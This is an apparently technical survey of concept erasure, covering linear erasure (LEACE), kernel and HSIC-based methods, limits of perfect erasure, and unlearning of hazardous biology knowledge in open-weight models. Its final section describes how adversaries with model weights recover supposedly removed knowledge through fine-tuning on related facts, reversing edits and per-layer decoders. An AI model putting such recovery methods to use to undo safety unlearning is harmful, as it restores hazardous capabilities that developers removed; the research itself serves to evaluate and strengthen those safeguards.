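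Hiding an attribute limits accuracy when the attribute and the label are correlated. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of the two groups whose true label is "yes", and let r₀ and r₁ be the shares that receive "yes" from the model. The error rate in each group is at least the difference between r and p. If the attribute is unreadable, r₀ and r₁ are equal, so the two error rates add up to at least |p₁ − p₀|. Suppose 80% of one group's tweets and 20% of the other's are happy. The error rates add up to at least 60%, so average accuracy across the groups cannot exceed 70%. Demographic parity imposes the same limit, because it also makes r₀ and r₁ equal. Equality of odds does not, since a perfect classifier satisfies it.

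Zhao and colleagues prove a limit that also covers partial hiding:

accuracy₀ + accuracy₁ ≤ 2 − D/3 + ADV

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' labels, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. ADV is the largest gap in rates of "yes" that any adversary can produce from the representation. In the example, D is 0.28, so when ADV is zero the formula limits average accuracy to 95%, a much looser limit than the 70% from the direct calculation. The same direct reasoning shows that replacing D/3 with |p₁ − p₀| gives a tighter limit.

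When Elazar and Goldberg skewed their race data in this way, training against five adversaries lowered accuracy on the emoji task from 79.5% to 71.5%, and the attacker still identified race 58.6% of the time. In their balanced data p₀ and p₁ were equal, so this limit cannot explain why adversarial training usually reduced task accuracy by two or three points.

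## Linear concept erasure

In the tweet experiment, the encoder was trained against only one network at a time, and other networks with the same architecture could still predict race. A defender worried only about linear predictors can block all of them at once with LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which uses a formula instead of adversarial training. However, its guarantee covers only linear predictors and certain losses, and most networks that later use a representation are nonlinear.

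### When every linear predictor fails

A linear predictor gives a representation x the scores b + Ax, where A is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. The *LEACE* paper defines guardedness relative to a class of predictors and a class of losses. X guards a concept Z if no predictor in the class predicts Z better than the best constant guess under any of those losses. The earlier definition by Ravfogel and colleagues used only log loss and allowed a leak of up to ε bits.

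LEACE's guarantee applies to all linear predictors and all convex losses. A loss is convex if the penalty for a weighted average of two scores never exceeds the same weighted average of their penalties. Log loss and squared error are convex.

Suppose that every group has the same average representation, μ. For any linear predictor and any convex loss L,

E[L(b + AX, Z)] = Σ P(Z = z) × E[L(b + AX, z) | Z = z]

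≥ Σ P(Z = z) × L(b + A E[X | Z = z], z)

= Σ P(Z = z) × L(b + Aμ, z)

where the sums run over the possible values z of the secret. The second line follows from Jensen's inequality and the third from the equal averages. The third line is the loss of someone who ignores the input and always gives the scores b + Aμ. Every linear predictor therefore does at least as badly as some constant guess.

The converse also holds, and log loss alone is enough to prove it. Suppose a secret equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The best constant guess assigns probability p to the value 1. If the adversary starts from this guess and adds small weights on the representation, the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights is proportional to p(μ − μ₁), where μ is the average representation over everyone and μ₁ is the average over people whose secret is 1. Unless μ₁ equals μ, the adversary can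 lower the loss by moving the weights against the gradient.

Equal averages are the same thing as zero covariance between the representation and the secret. If Zⱼ is 1 for members of group j and 0 for everyone else, then

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) × (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ])

A defender can check this condition by computing averages, without training an attacker. The result is exact for the data used to compute the averages but only approximate for new people, whose averages will differ a little.

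### The smallest edit that works

An edit of the form Px + b hides the secret from every linear predictor exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0, where Σ_XZ is the matrix of covariances between the representation and the secret. Shrinking the revealing part of the representation is not enough, because an adversary can compensate with larger weights. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested a filter that shrinks directions without deleting them, on three language models and seven attributes. Freshly fitted linear probes averaged 89.3% accuracy both before and after filtering.

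Replacing every representation with zeros would satisfy the condition but leave nothing useful. LEACE is the edit that satisfies it with the smallest mean squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

The formula works in three steps:

1. Subtract the mean μ and multiply by W, which "whitens" the data, so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated.
2. Apply Q, which keeps only the part that correlates with the secret.
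3. Undo the whitening with W⁺ and subtract the result from x.

The defender needs labelled examples to calculate W, Q and μ, but can then edit new representations without knowing their labels. When the secret has two values, the formula simplifies. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the representation and c the list of its covariances with the secret. Then

r(x) = x − c × [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

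For example, let x₂ and z be independent signs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let x₁ = x₂ + z. (This is an example from the *LEACE* paper with the coordinates swapped.) Both coordinates average zero. If the label is 1 for z = +1 and 0 for z = −1, the quantities in the formula are

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

Σ⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]

c = (0.5, 0)

It follows that cᵀΣ⁻¹x = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) and cᵀΣ⁻¹c = 0.25, so

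r(x) = (x₁, x₂) − (0.5, 0) × 2(x₁ − x₂) = (x₂, x₂)

The mean squared change is E[(x₁ − x₂)²] = 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. Setting x₁ to zero would also hide z, but the mean squared change would be E[x₁²] = 2.

| z | Original (x₁, x₂) | After LEACE | After setting x₁ to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| +1 | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| −1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| −1 | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

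Before the edit, x₁ − x₂ gives z exactly. After either edit, the two groups occupy the same points, so in this example no adversary of any kind can tell them apart. A newly trained classifier could do equally well with either version, since both contain only the information in x₂. The smaller edit is better for an existing network that still uses x₁, because it replaces x₁ with the best remaining estimate instead of a zero.

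Even the smallest edit that erases one concept can damage another if the two share a direction. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers, with features A and B at opposite ends of one axis. LEACE reduced the AUC for detecting B from 0.853 to 0.502, about chance, but it also doubled the network's error in reconstructing A. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the smallest overall change to the representation but not that any particular use of it will be preserved.

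### Why high accuracy is still possible

The guarantee doesn't cover an adversary trying to maximize accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. A guess changes from wrong to right when its score crosses a threshold, and moving the score further makes no difference.

In the earlier example of the product of two signs, each group's average is zero, so LEACE leaves the data unchanged. A linear rule with a threshold therefore still identifies the group correctly in three cases out of four.

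Outliers make the gap much larger. Suppose the representation is a single number. In the first group it is +1 for 99% of people and −99 for the rest, and in the second it is −1 for 99% and +99 for the rest. Both groups average zero, so LEACE again changes nothing. An adversary who guesses the first group whenever the number is positive is right 99% of the time. Under log loss, a linear predictor gains nothing from the number, because the large penalties for its rare mistakes would outweigh the gains from its correct guesses.

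The same example shows that using LEACE does not guarantee fair decisions. Equal averages ensure that any linear score has the same average in each group, which the *LEACE* paper calls statistical parity. But a company that accepts everyone with a positive score would still accept 99% of the first group and 1% of the second.

Ravfogel and colleagues therefore also define guardedness in terms of accuracy. They prove that if two groups are equally common and no linear rule can tell them apart with more than 50% + ε accuracy, then the two groups' rates of "yes" from any linear yes-or-no classifier differ by at most 2ε. If the limit is 52%, for instance, the rates can differ by at most four percentage points. A developer who promises equal decisions needs this version of guardedness, which equal averages do not guarantee.

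### What a later classifier can leak

Suppose a company erases gender from its representations of job applicants, trains a linear classifier on the result and publishes only the classifier's labels. Researchers had often assumed that these labels could not reveal gender. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this assumption for log-linear predictors, which turn linear scores into probabilities.

For a classifier with two labels, the labels provably leak no more than the representation did, provided that the adversary's predictors are "discretized". A discretized predictor can assign only two probabilities, such as 75% on one side of a line and 25% on the other. This holds because the adversary could have made any guess based on a yes-or-no label by applying a thresholded linear rule directly to the representation.

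The theorem would be false without the restriction to discretized predictors. Ordinary log-linear predictors extract 0 bits about z from the two-sign data. Now suppose a classifier answers "yes" when x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive and "no" otherwise. It answers "yes" in only one of the four cases, where z is +1. In the three "no" cases, z is +1 once. The classifier's answer therefore provides 0.31 bits about z, which an ordinary log-linear predictor can extract. LEACE does not prevent this leak, because the groups' averages were already equal.

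A linear classifier with four labels can reveal the group of every point in the two-sign data, where one group occupies two opposite quadrants of the plane and the other group occupies the remaining two. The classifier identifies the quadrant by giving its labels the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) and choosing the label with the highest score. A second linear model that sees only this label can then assign each quadrant to the correct group. Both models compute linear scores, but choosing the highest score is nonlinear.

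Ravfogel and colleagues found that this also works on real text. They used RLACE, an earlier method that trains a linear edit against a linear adversary, to hide gender in a language model's representations of short biographies. They then trained two models together, one to give each biography a label and the other to predict gender from that label. Four to eight different labels, unrelated to profession, were enough to recover gender almost completely. Ordinary classifiers trained to choose between two professions revealed much less about gender. The danger is therefore greatest when an adversary can choose the classifier.

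### Scrubbing every layer

Later layers of a network can rebuild a concept that was erased at an earlier layer, so concept scrubbing applies LEACE at every layer in turn. The researcher calculates and applies an edit at the first layer, runs the edited representations through to the next layer, and calculates a new edit there. The edits can't all be calculated on the original network, because each one changes the averages in the layers after it.

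Earlier methods removed too much to be practical. Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, trains a linear classifier, deletes the directions it used and repeats. The *LEACE* paper compares INLP with its own method, LEACE, at erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one layer of BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of tags.

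The researchers then scrubbed parts of speech from seven larger language models and measured how well the models predicted text. The table gives the loss for four of them in bits per byte (lower is better). SAL, another linear method, also meets the equal-averages condition but makes a larger edit, like setting x₁ to zero in the worked example. The random edit deletes the same number of randomly chosen dimensions.

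| Model | No edit | Random edit | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The researchers took this as strong evidence that language models rely on linearly readable information about parts of speech. The random edits make that conclusion plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. SAL and LEACE remove the same linear information but give very different losses, so some of the increase in loss must come from other damage. After LEACE, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a table of word frequencies, which contains no grammar. Losing part-of-speech information cannot explain that by itself, so the edits must also have given later layers inputs they could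 not handle.

A probe's success in reading a property is also a poor guide to whether the network uses that property. In BERT, linear probes identified parts of speech best from the earlier layers, but erasing this information from a single layer did the most harm at layer 11, near the end.

### Later layers as a nonlinear adversary

A network's later layers apply nonlinear steps to the erased representation. If a layer receives the signs x₁ and x₂, it can compute their product z and use it immediately. Scrubbing the next layer removes the linear trace of z, but not what the network has already computed from it. The linear guarantee therefore doesn't show that the network has stopped using the concept, nor does it prevent an outsider from recovering the concept with a nonlinear probe, as *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) points out.

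Further training can make this worse. The *LEACE* paper left open whether a network trained under such an edit would learn to store the concept in a nonlinear form. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found something close to this in an image network trained to classify birds while LEACE at a middle layer hid whether the background was land or water. A fresh linear probe at that layer did little better than chance, but a nonlinear one identified the background almost perfectly. Two layers later, linear probes could identify it again. LEACE had made the average representation the same for both backgrounds, but the representations still spread out in different directions around that average, and the next layers could turn that difference back into a linear signal.

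Fel and colleagues repeatedly recalculated a linear edit to erase a concept while training a small simulated network. When they recalculated it often, the network learned to store the concept as a product with other features. Linear probes could no longer read the concept, but the network used it about as well as before. When they removed the nonlinear layer after the edit, the network still stored the product but could not use it. Linear erasure can therefore stop a network from using a concept if everything after the edit is linear, which in a deep network is true only near the output.

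The *LEACE* paper conjectures that no tractable edit can stop an adversary who can use any nonlinear predictor without destroying the representation, unless the defender knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the representation could contain the secret in encrypted form, and the defender would have no practical way to find what to remove.

### Concepts stored as directions

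Linear erasure would still be enough in practice if networks stored concepts only in linear form. The *LEACE* paper makes this argument for its method, citing evidence that networks encode many features as directions in representation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the claim, that all features are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. Plenty of evidence supports the weak version. Researchers have found linear directions in various language models for sentiment, truthfulness, grammatical number, and the latitude and longitude of places.

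The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is false, but not every counterexample is a problem for erasure. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. No single direction represents the day, but the seven days have different average representations that span the plane of the circle, so LEACE would delete the whole plane. Other researchers have found concentric arrangements in recurrent networks, which are harder to erase. If each value of a concept forms a ring around the same centre, all the averages are equal and LEACE does nothing.

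Whether a concept is linear can also depend on how the defender describes it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A piece's colour is in effect the product of two signs, one for whose piece it is and one for which colour is about to move. If a defender erased colour with LEACE, ownership would still be readable, and anyone who also knew whose turn it was could work out the colour.

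Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear storage is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly treats the linear storage hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Even if features are stored linearly, nonlinear readers may also be a concern. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) assumes linear storage and still finds a gap between what linear and nonlinear readers can recover.

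The reply is strongest when the network will not be trained further and the defender has checked the specific concept at the edited layer. In that case, the later layers learned to use the concept in its linear form and have not been trained to use any other. The reply is weak when the network keeps learning after the edit, and it does not apply to outsiders who can train their own nonlinear probe.

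## Gender in biographies and nonlinear probes

Much of the research on stopping nonlinear probes uses Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies from the web. Each biography is labeled with one of 28 professions and a binary gender. The aim is to edit a language model's representation of the text so that it still reveals the profession but not the gender. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) used a version with 399,423 biographies. Before any editing, its nonlinear probes identified gender from BERT's representations with 99.4% accuracy and profession with 80% accuracy. Always guessing "male", the majority label, would be right for about 53.7% of biographies.

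### Erasing gender in a kernel's feature space

One way to defend against nonlinear adversaries is to apply linear erasure to a longer list of features. A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two inputs are and equals the dot product of their feature lists, Φ(x) and Φ(y). For inputs of two numbers, the kernel (x·y + 1)² corresponds to six features, each multiplied by a fixed number: a constant, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. A linear rule on these features recovers the secret in the two-sign example because it can use the product x₁x₂. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), corresponds to infinitely many features. Its bandwidth σ sets how close two points must be to count as similar.

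In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) trained a projection to remove one direction from a kernel's feature space, against a linear adversary trained to predict gender from what remained. They then trained a separate network to make a matching edit to the original representation. They tested the result on vectors for single words with a male or female bias. Before the edit, every kernel adversary had identified gender from these vectors more than 99% of the time.

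| Kernel used for the erasure | Adversary with the same kernel | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 97% |
| Equal mixture of kernels | 49% | 97% |

The edits hindered the adversary they were built for but hardly affected the neural network. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial kernel with different settings still recovered gender 98% of the time. The researchers had hypothesised that a single kernel would capture gender completely, but they found none that did.

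The Bias in Bios evaluation measured only profession accuracy, which fell from 76.9% to 74.2%. That small loss is not very impressive if the edit left gender as readable in the biographies as it was in the word vectors.

### Equal averages and equal distributions

Linear erasure in a feature space only equalises the groups' average features, so a rule that processes those features further can still tell the groups apart. Suppose a representation is a single number x, with the features x and x². In one group, x is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the other, x is 0 with probability 1/2, and +√2 or −√2 with probability 1/4 each. The average of x is 0 and the average of x² is 1 in both groups, so linear erasure changes nothing. But (x² − 1)² is always 0 in the first group and 1 in the second.

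Some kernels, called characteristic, have enough features to exclude such cases, so two distributions with the same average features must be identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but polynomial kernels are not. Using a characteristic kernel does not fix the 2022 method, however, because its projection deletes a direction from Φ(x). The result is generally no longer the feature list of any possible input, so equal averages no longer imply equal distributions. As Akbari and colleagues point out, an adversary can still use nonlinear patterns within the feature space. The defender needs to edit the representation first and then compare the features of the edited version.

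The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) makes this comparison. In general, it adds up the squared covariances between functions of the representation and functions of the secret, with a limit on how sharply the functions may vary. Akbari and colleagues illustrate the need for such functions with two variables whose correlation is only 0.03 but rises to 0.88 after suitable nonlinear transformations. Write X for the original representation, R for the edited one and Z for the secret. If Z is a group label, HSIC can take the form

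HSIC(R, Z) = Σ P(Z = j)² × ‖average Φ(R) in group j − average Φ(R) overall‖²

With a characteristic kernel, this is zero exactly when R and Z are independent. A computer doesn't need to list the infinitely many features, because the squared distance between two groups' averages is

average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

For the two groups above and σ = 1, this gives 0.5677 + 0.5612 − 2 × 0.5463 = 0.036. With σ = 0.1, it gives 0.87. The groups are perfectly distinguishable in both cases, so a small positive value does not mean the leak is small. An encoder can also push HSIC towards zero just by shrinking all its outputs, so developers first rescale each representation to a fixed length.

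### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues built their erasure method, Obliviator, around HSIC. It alternates between two steps:

1. Train a small network to lower the HSIC between its output and gender. The same training objective rewards a high HSIC between the output and the information worth keeping, which means the original representation, the network's current input and, if labels exist, the profession.
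2. Search the kernel's feature space for functions of that output that have zero covariance with gender and the highest possible covariance with the information worth keeping. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

The second step has an exact solution and makes useful information easier for the next network to find. When the researchers trained a single network on the whole objective instead, both accuracies fell and then oscillated, without reaching full erasure.

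After each round, the researchers trained fresh probes for gender and profession and plotted utility against erasure. They used three neural networks and seven support vector machines, a kind of kernel classifier, and took the highest gender accuracy as the result. On BERT's original representations, the best older method left gender accuracy 8 points above the majority baseline, while Obliviator reduced it to the baseline. The last few points took the most computing time. Cutting gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, but cutting it from 60% to the baseline took 324 seconds.

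These methods also reduce utility the most. In a comparison in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56% when gender accuracy was near 56%, or at 61% when it could use profession labels. Akbari and colleagues got better results with representations from larger language models. They concluded that the trade-off reflects how a particular model entangles gender with profession, not necessarily a real-world link between the two.

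This is partly right, but the correlation in the data also matters. In a test on tweets, the researchers varied how strongly race and sentiment were correlated. When the accuracy of predicting race was reduced to 55%, sentiment accuracy was 74.5% in balanced data and 57.8% when one group wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. The erasure method is a third cause, since a later method kept far more of the profession information in the same BERT representations.

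### The conditional autoencoder

That later method, from October 2026, is a conditional autoencoder. An encoder e turns the original representation X into R, a list of 512 numbers. A decoder d receives R together with the true gender Z and tries to rebuild X. Training minimises

average of ‖X − d(R, Z)‖² + λ × HSIC(R, Z)

The decoder is given gender directly, so the encoder doesn't need to store it, and the HSIC term penalises the encoder if it does. The reconstruction term rewards the encoder for keeping everything else. Unlike adversarial training, this method has no second network whose failure the developer has to interpret.

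The paper's main theorem describes the ideal case. It assumes that X is a function of Z and some remaining content U, that different combinations of the two always give different representations, and that U and Z are independent. If the decoder rebuilds X perfectly and R is independent of Z, then

I(X; R) = H(X | Z) = H(U)

The proof takes a few lines. R depends only on X, so knowing Z as well as X adds nothing to what one can say about R. Therefore

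I(X; R) = I(X, Z; R) = I(Z; R) + I(X; R | Z)

Independence makes I(Z; R) zero, and the last term equals H(X | Z) − H(X | R, Z). Perfect reconstruction makes H(X | R, Z) zero, which leaves H(X | Z). No other representation independent of Z can hold more information, because H(X | R, Z) is never negative.

The theorem shows that an ideal edit keeps as much as possible. The protection against every adversary comes from the premise that R and Z are independent, and the theorem does not show that training achieves this independence. The paper states that its guarantees apply to representations that meet the conditions, and that training on a finite sample may not produce such representations.

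The assumption that U and Z are independent is also doubtful for biographies, because profession is part of the content worth keeping and some professions have many more women than men. A simulation tested what happens when the assumption fails by making one of three content variables steadily more dependent on the secret. Probes for the secret stayed near chance throughout, so violating the assumption did not cause a leak in this simulation. It did cause a loss of content, as the dependent variable gradually became unreadable while the two unrelated ones remained almost intact.

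On the biographies, the method kept profession accuracy at about 74%, with gender accuracy near 56%, without using profession labels. The researchers then attacked the edited representations with three other kinds of probe. The table also gives results for hiding race while predicting whether a tweet mentions another user.

| Probe | Gender, biographies | Race, tweets with mentions |
|---|---|---|
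| Always guess the majority | 53.7% | 50.1% |
| Four-layer neural network | 55.6% | 52.9% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% |

The best gender probe has an advantage of 0.07 over the baseline, and the best race probe has an advantage of 0.14. Both are low compared with an accuracy of 99.4% before the edit. They make the edit look slightly more effective than it is, because the researchers trained each model from five random starts and reported the one with the best trade-off. On the tweets, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks up the most similar training examples, found a leak more than twice as large as the neural network did.

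### Limits on perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies a finite set of possible representations, each belonging to only one group. H(X | Z) is again the upper limit on how much information about X can survive perfect erasure of Z. An edit that keeps u bits about X must leak at least u − H(X | Z) bits about Z. Some information can survive perfect erasure whenever there are more possible representations than groups.

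In principle, perfectly erasing gender requires losing little information. If X fully determines the binary gender label Z, a perfect edit can keep up to H(X) − H(Z) bits of information about X, so it need not lose more than one bit.

The groups' distributions determine whether an edit can reach the ceiling. Suppose 70% of men have representation x₁ and 30% have x₂, while 70% of women have x₃ and 30% have x₄. The defender can give x₁ and x₃ the code a, and x₂ and x₄ the code b. The codes are independent of gender, and anyone who knows a person's code and gender can work out the original representation. This works because the two distributions have the same probabilities, 70% and 30%, and differ only in which representations have them.

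The paper states that unequal distributions make the ceiling unreachable. That is true for an edit without randomness, but a random edit can still reach it. Suppose women are split evenly between x₃ and x₄. The defender can use three codes, assigned at random in these proportions:

| Original | Share of its group | Given code a | Given code b | Given code c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (men) | 70% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
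| x₂ (men) | 30% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| x₃ (women) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| x₄ (women) | 50% | 0% | 20% | 30% |

Both groups receive the codes a, b and c in the proportions 50, 20 and 30, so the code is independent of gender. The code and the gender together still determine the original, so the edit keeps all of H(X | Z). Because the autoencoder's encoder is deterministic, it can meet both conditions of its theorem only if the two groups' distributions match apart from relabelling, which real biographies are unlikely to satisfy exactly.

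The ceiling on mutual information is also no guide to how accurately an employer could still predict professions, because it limits the amount of information regardless of its use. If all representations are equally common within two groups of equal size, any one-to-one pairing of men's representations with women's reaches the ceiling, even one that gives a male surgeon and a female teacher the same code. A reader who knows the person's gender could recover the profession, but a classifier that sees only the code could not tell whether the person is a surgeon or a teacher.

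### What a probe result can certify

Each probe gives only a lower limit on the leak, so probe accuracies near the baseline do not establish that R and Z are independent in the population. Several results on these benchmarks show how far below the actual leak that limit can be.

In one trial, Akbari and colleagues tested a four-layer encoder without Obliviator's repeated rounds. Neural network probes performed at chance, while a support vector machine with a narrow kernel reached about 80%. After the researchers used Obliviator's second step to reduce the number of dimensions in the output, the same kind of neural network did about as well as the support vector machine. The information had still been present, but the earlier networks had been unable to learn the rule. The researchers therefore also checked whether a flexible network could fit the gender labels of its own training examples.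 After the full procedure it could not, which is better evidence that the groups overlap than a failure on new examples.

Different measures of leakage can also disagree about which edit is better. Saillenfest and Lemberger compared their method, LEOPARD, with two older ones, FaRM and KRaM, and reported both probe accuracy and description length. LEOPARD deletes dimensions until the groups' remaining distributions match by a kernel measure. Description length measures how much effort a probe needs to predict the labels, so a higher value suggests a better edit.

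| Edit | Gender accuracy | Description length (kilobits) | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 2.7 | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 236.9 | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 211.8 | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 193.5 | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 192.2 | 65.5% |

FaRM is the worst of these edits by accuracy and the best by description length. A defender worried about an adversary with few labelled examples might reasonably prefer it, while one who expects a well-resourced adversary should give more weight to accuracy.

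An adversary may also know how the edit works. The autoencoder paper tested this case with edits that make a language model's representations of toxic prompts resemble those of harmless ones. After an edit called MiMiC, newly trained probes detected toxicity 71.3% of the time. When the researchers first reversed the edit using its known formula, the figure rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unedited representations.

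A direct test of independence does not require choosing a probe. The researchers ran one on the tweets but not on the biographies. They computed HSIC on new data and compared it with 500 values computed after shuffling the race labels. They rejected independence if the original value exceeded about 95% of the shuffled ones, so an independent representation would fail about one test in 20.

| Tweets per test | Rejections in 20 tests, mention task | Rejections in 20 tests, sentiment task |
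|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 13 | 10 |

The tests detected no dependence between race and the edited representation with 1,000 tweets, but they did with 5,000. The edit greatly weakened the dependence, since every test detected it in unedited BERT representations with only 1,000 tweets. But requiring an adversary to collect more data is a much weaker protection than independence, especially when tweets are easy to collect.

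Even a test that never rejects would not show that gender has been removed. Suppose an edited representation consists of 512 random signs and gender is the product of 20 of them. Any 19 of those signs are independent of gender, so ordinary probes, which improve a rule gradually, would stay at chance. HSIC would be above zero in the population but far too small to detect in a realistic sample. Yet an adversary who suspected this pattern could treat each labelled biography as an equation and identify the 20 signs from little more than 512 examples. There is no evidence that the autoencoder produces such a code, but the small networks that Fel and colleagues trained under linear erasure did learn to encode a concept as a product.

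A defender who wants a certificate that holds against every function can limit R to, for example, 1,000 possible values. An auditor can then count how often each value occurs for each gender and estimate the accuracy of the best possible rule for predicting gender from R. With 200,000 biographies of each gender, the sampling error in that accuracy averages at most about 3.5 percentage points, whatever the adversary's computing power. A thousand values are enough to distinguish 28 professions, but they would lose much of the other detail in 512 continuous numbers.

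## Hazardous biology in models anyone can download

The probes in the gender experiments could only read representations they could not change, but anyone who downloads an open-weight language model can train it further. Some developers want to publish such models without the knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Thousands of documents contribute to that knowledge, so methods for deleting single records are of little use. A removal claim also has to cover adversaries who have the weights and some relevant text and can pay for more training.

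### What a low test score shows

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover topics close to dangerous information, but not the information itself. Each has four answer options, so blind guessing scores 25%.

The same paper introduced an unlearning method that researchers now call RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. It fine-tunes a model on a "forget set" of hazardous text and a "retain set" of ordinary text. Let h(x) be the representation of a text x at one chosen layer before unlearning, and h′(x) the representation afterwards. An early form of the method, called CUT, minimises

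average of ‖h′(x) − (h(x) + c·u)‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h′(x) − h(x)‖² over the retain set

The first term pushes the representations of hazardous text a distance c in a direction u, and the second keeps the representations of other text in place. CUT calculates u by subtracting the representation of a prompt that describes the model as an expert from that of a prompt that describes it as a novice. In its later form, RMU steers the representations of hazardous text towards a random vector instead.

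CUT reduced one 7-billion-parameter model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. A 34-billion-parameter model's biology score fell from 76.3% to 30.9%. Linear probes at every layer did only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that the method does more than mask the knowledge. But their main adversary could only send prompts to a model on a company's servers and read the outputs.

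The formula suggests that an adversary with the weights could do better. If the first term reached its minimum, the new representation of a hazardous text would be the old one plus a fixed vector. Subtracting that vector would restore the old representation exactly, so no information would have been lost. The researchers also found it sufficient to update three layers, so the other layers keep what they had stored. A score near 25% shows that the network no longer turns its stored information into correct answers. The failed probes show little more, because they test what the disrupted network computes, and a small repair to the weights could change that.

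### Training on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, looked for information that unlearning had left in the weights. They divided the removed facts into five parts, fine-tuned the unlearned model on four and asked it about the fifth. They held out the fifth part because fine-tuning could have retaught the model any facts it included. They also chose facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, so any large improvement on the fifth part had to come from information already in the weights.

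They tried RMU and two other methods on a model with 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the unlearned models and the original on the same 628 facts. For facts learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, the unlearned models from all three methods reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on held-out facts. As a control, the researchers invented birthdays for people with made-up names. A model that had not seen any of these birthdays before fine-tuning got at most 31.2% of the held-out ones right, so the fine-tuning itself taught it almost nothing about them.

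Unlearning worked better on birthdays that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning, with two of the three methods keeping recovery below 35%. Tests that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes knowledge from pretraining.

More recently, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained a separate decoder for each layer to write answers from its representations. They used 80% of the questions about the removed material for training and the rest for testing. When asked for the year of a celebrity's stag party, three unlearned models gave wrong years, but decoders three layers before the end gave the right one, 2005. RMU had passed linear probes on hazardous biology, but these decoders recovered a good deal from models unlearned with it. Some of the decoders' success may come from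 what they learned from the training questions, and a comparison with a model that never saw the material would show how much.

The researchers also show how a model's representations can contain information that is missing from its outputs. A language model's last layer gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 5. If a fact moves the representation only in a direction that raises all the scores equally, the fact can't be recovered from the output, but a new decoder can still read it from the representation.

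Reisizadeh and colleagues then trained models against such decoders, much as Elazar and Goldberg had trained against a classifier. They tested the result on news articles by fine-tuning on a small part of the removed text for 75 weight updates. The new method slowed the return of the text but did not prevent it. The model's score for repeating articles word for word rose from 0.9 to 26.8 out of 100, compared with a rise from 0 to 41.3 for an earlier method designed to resist relearning.

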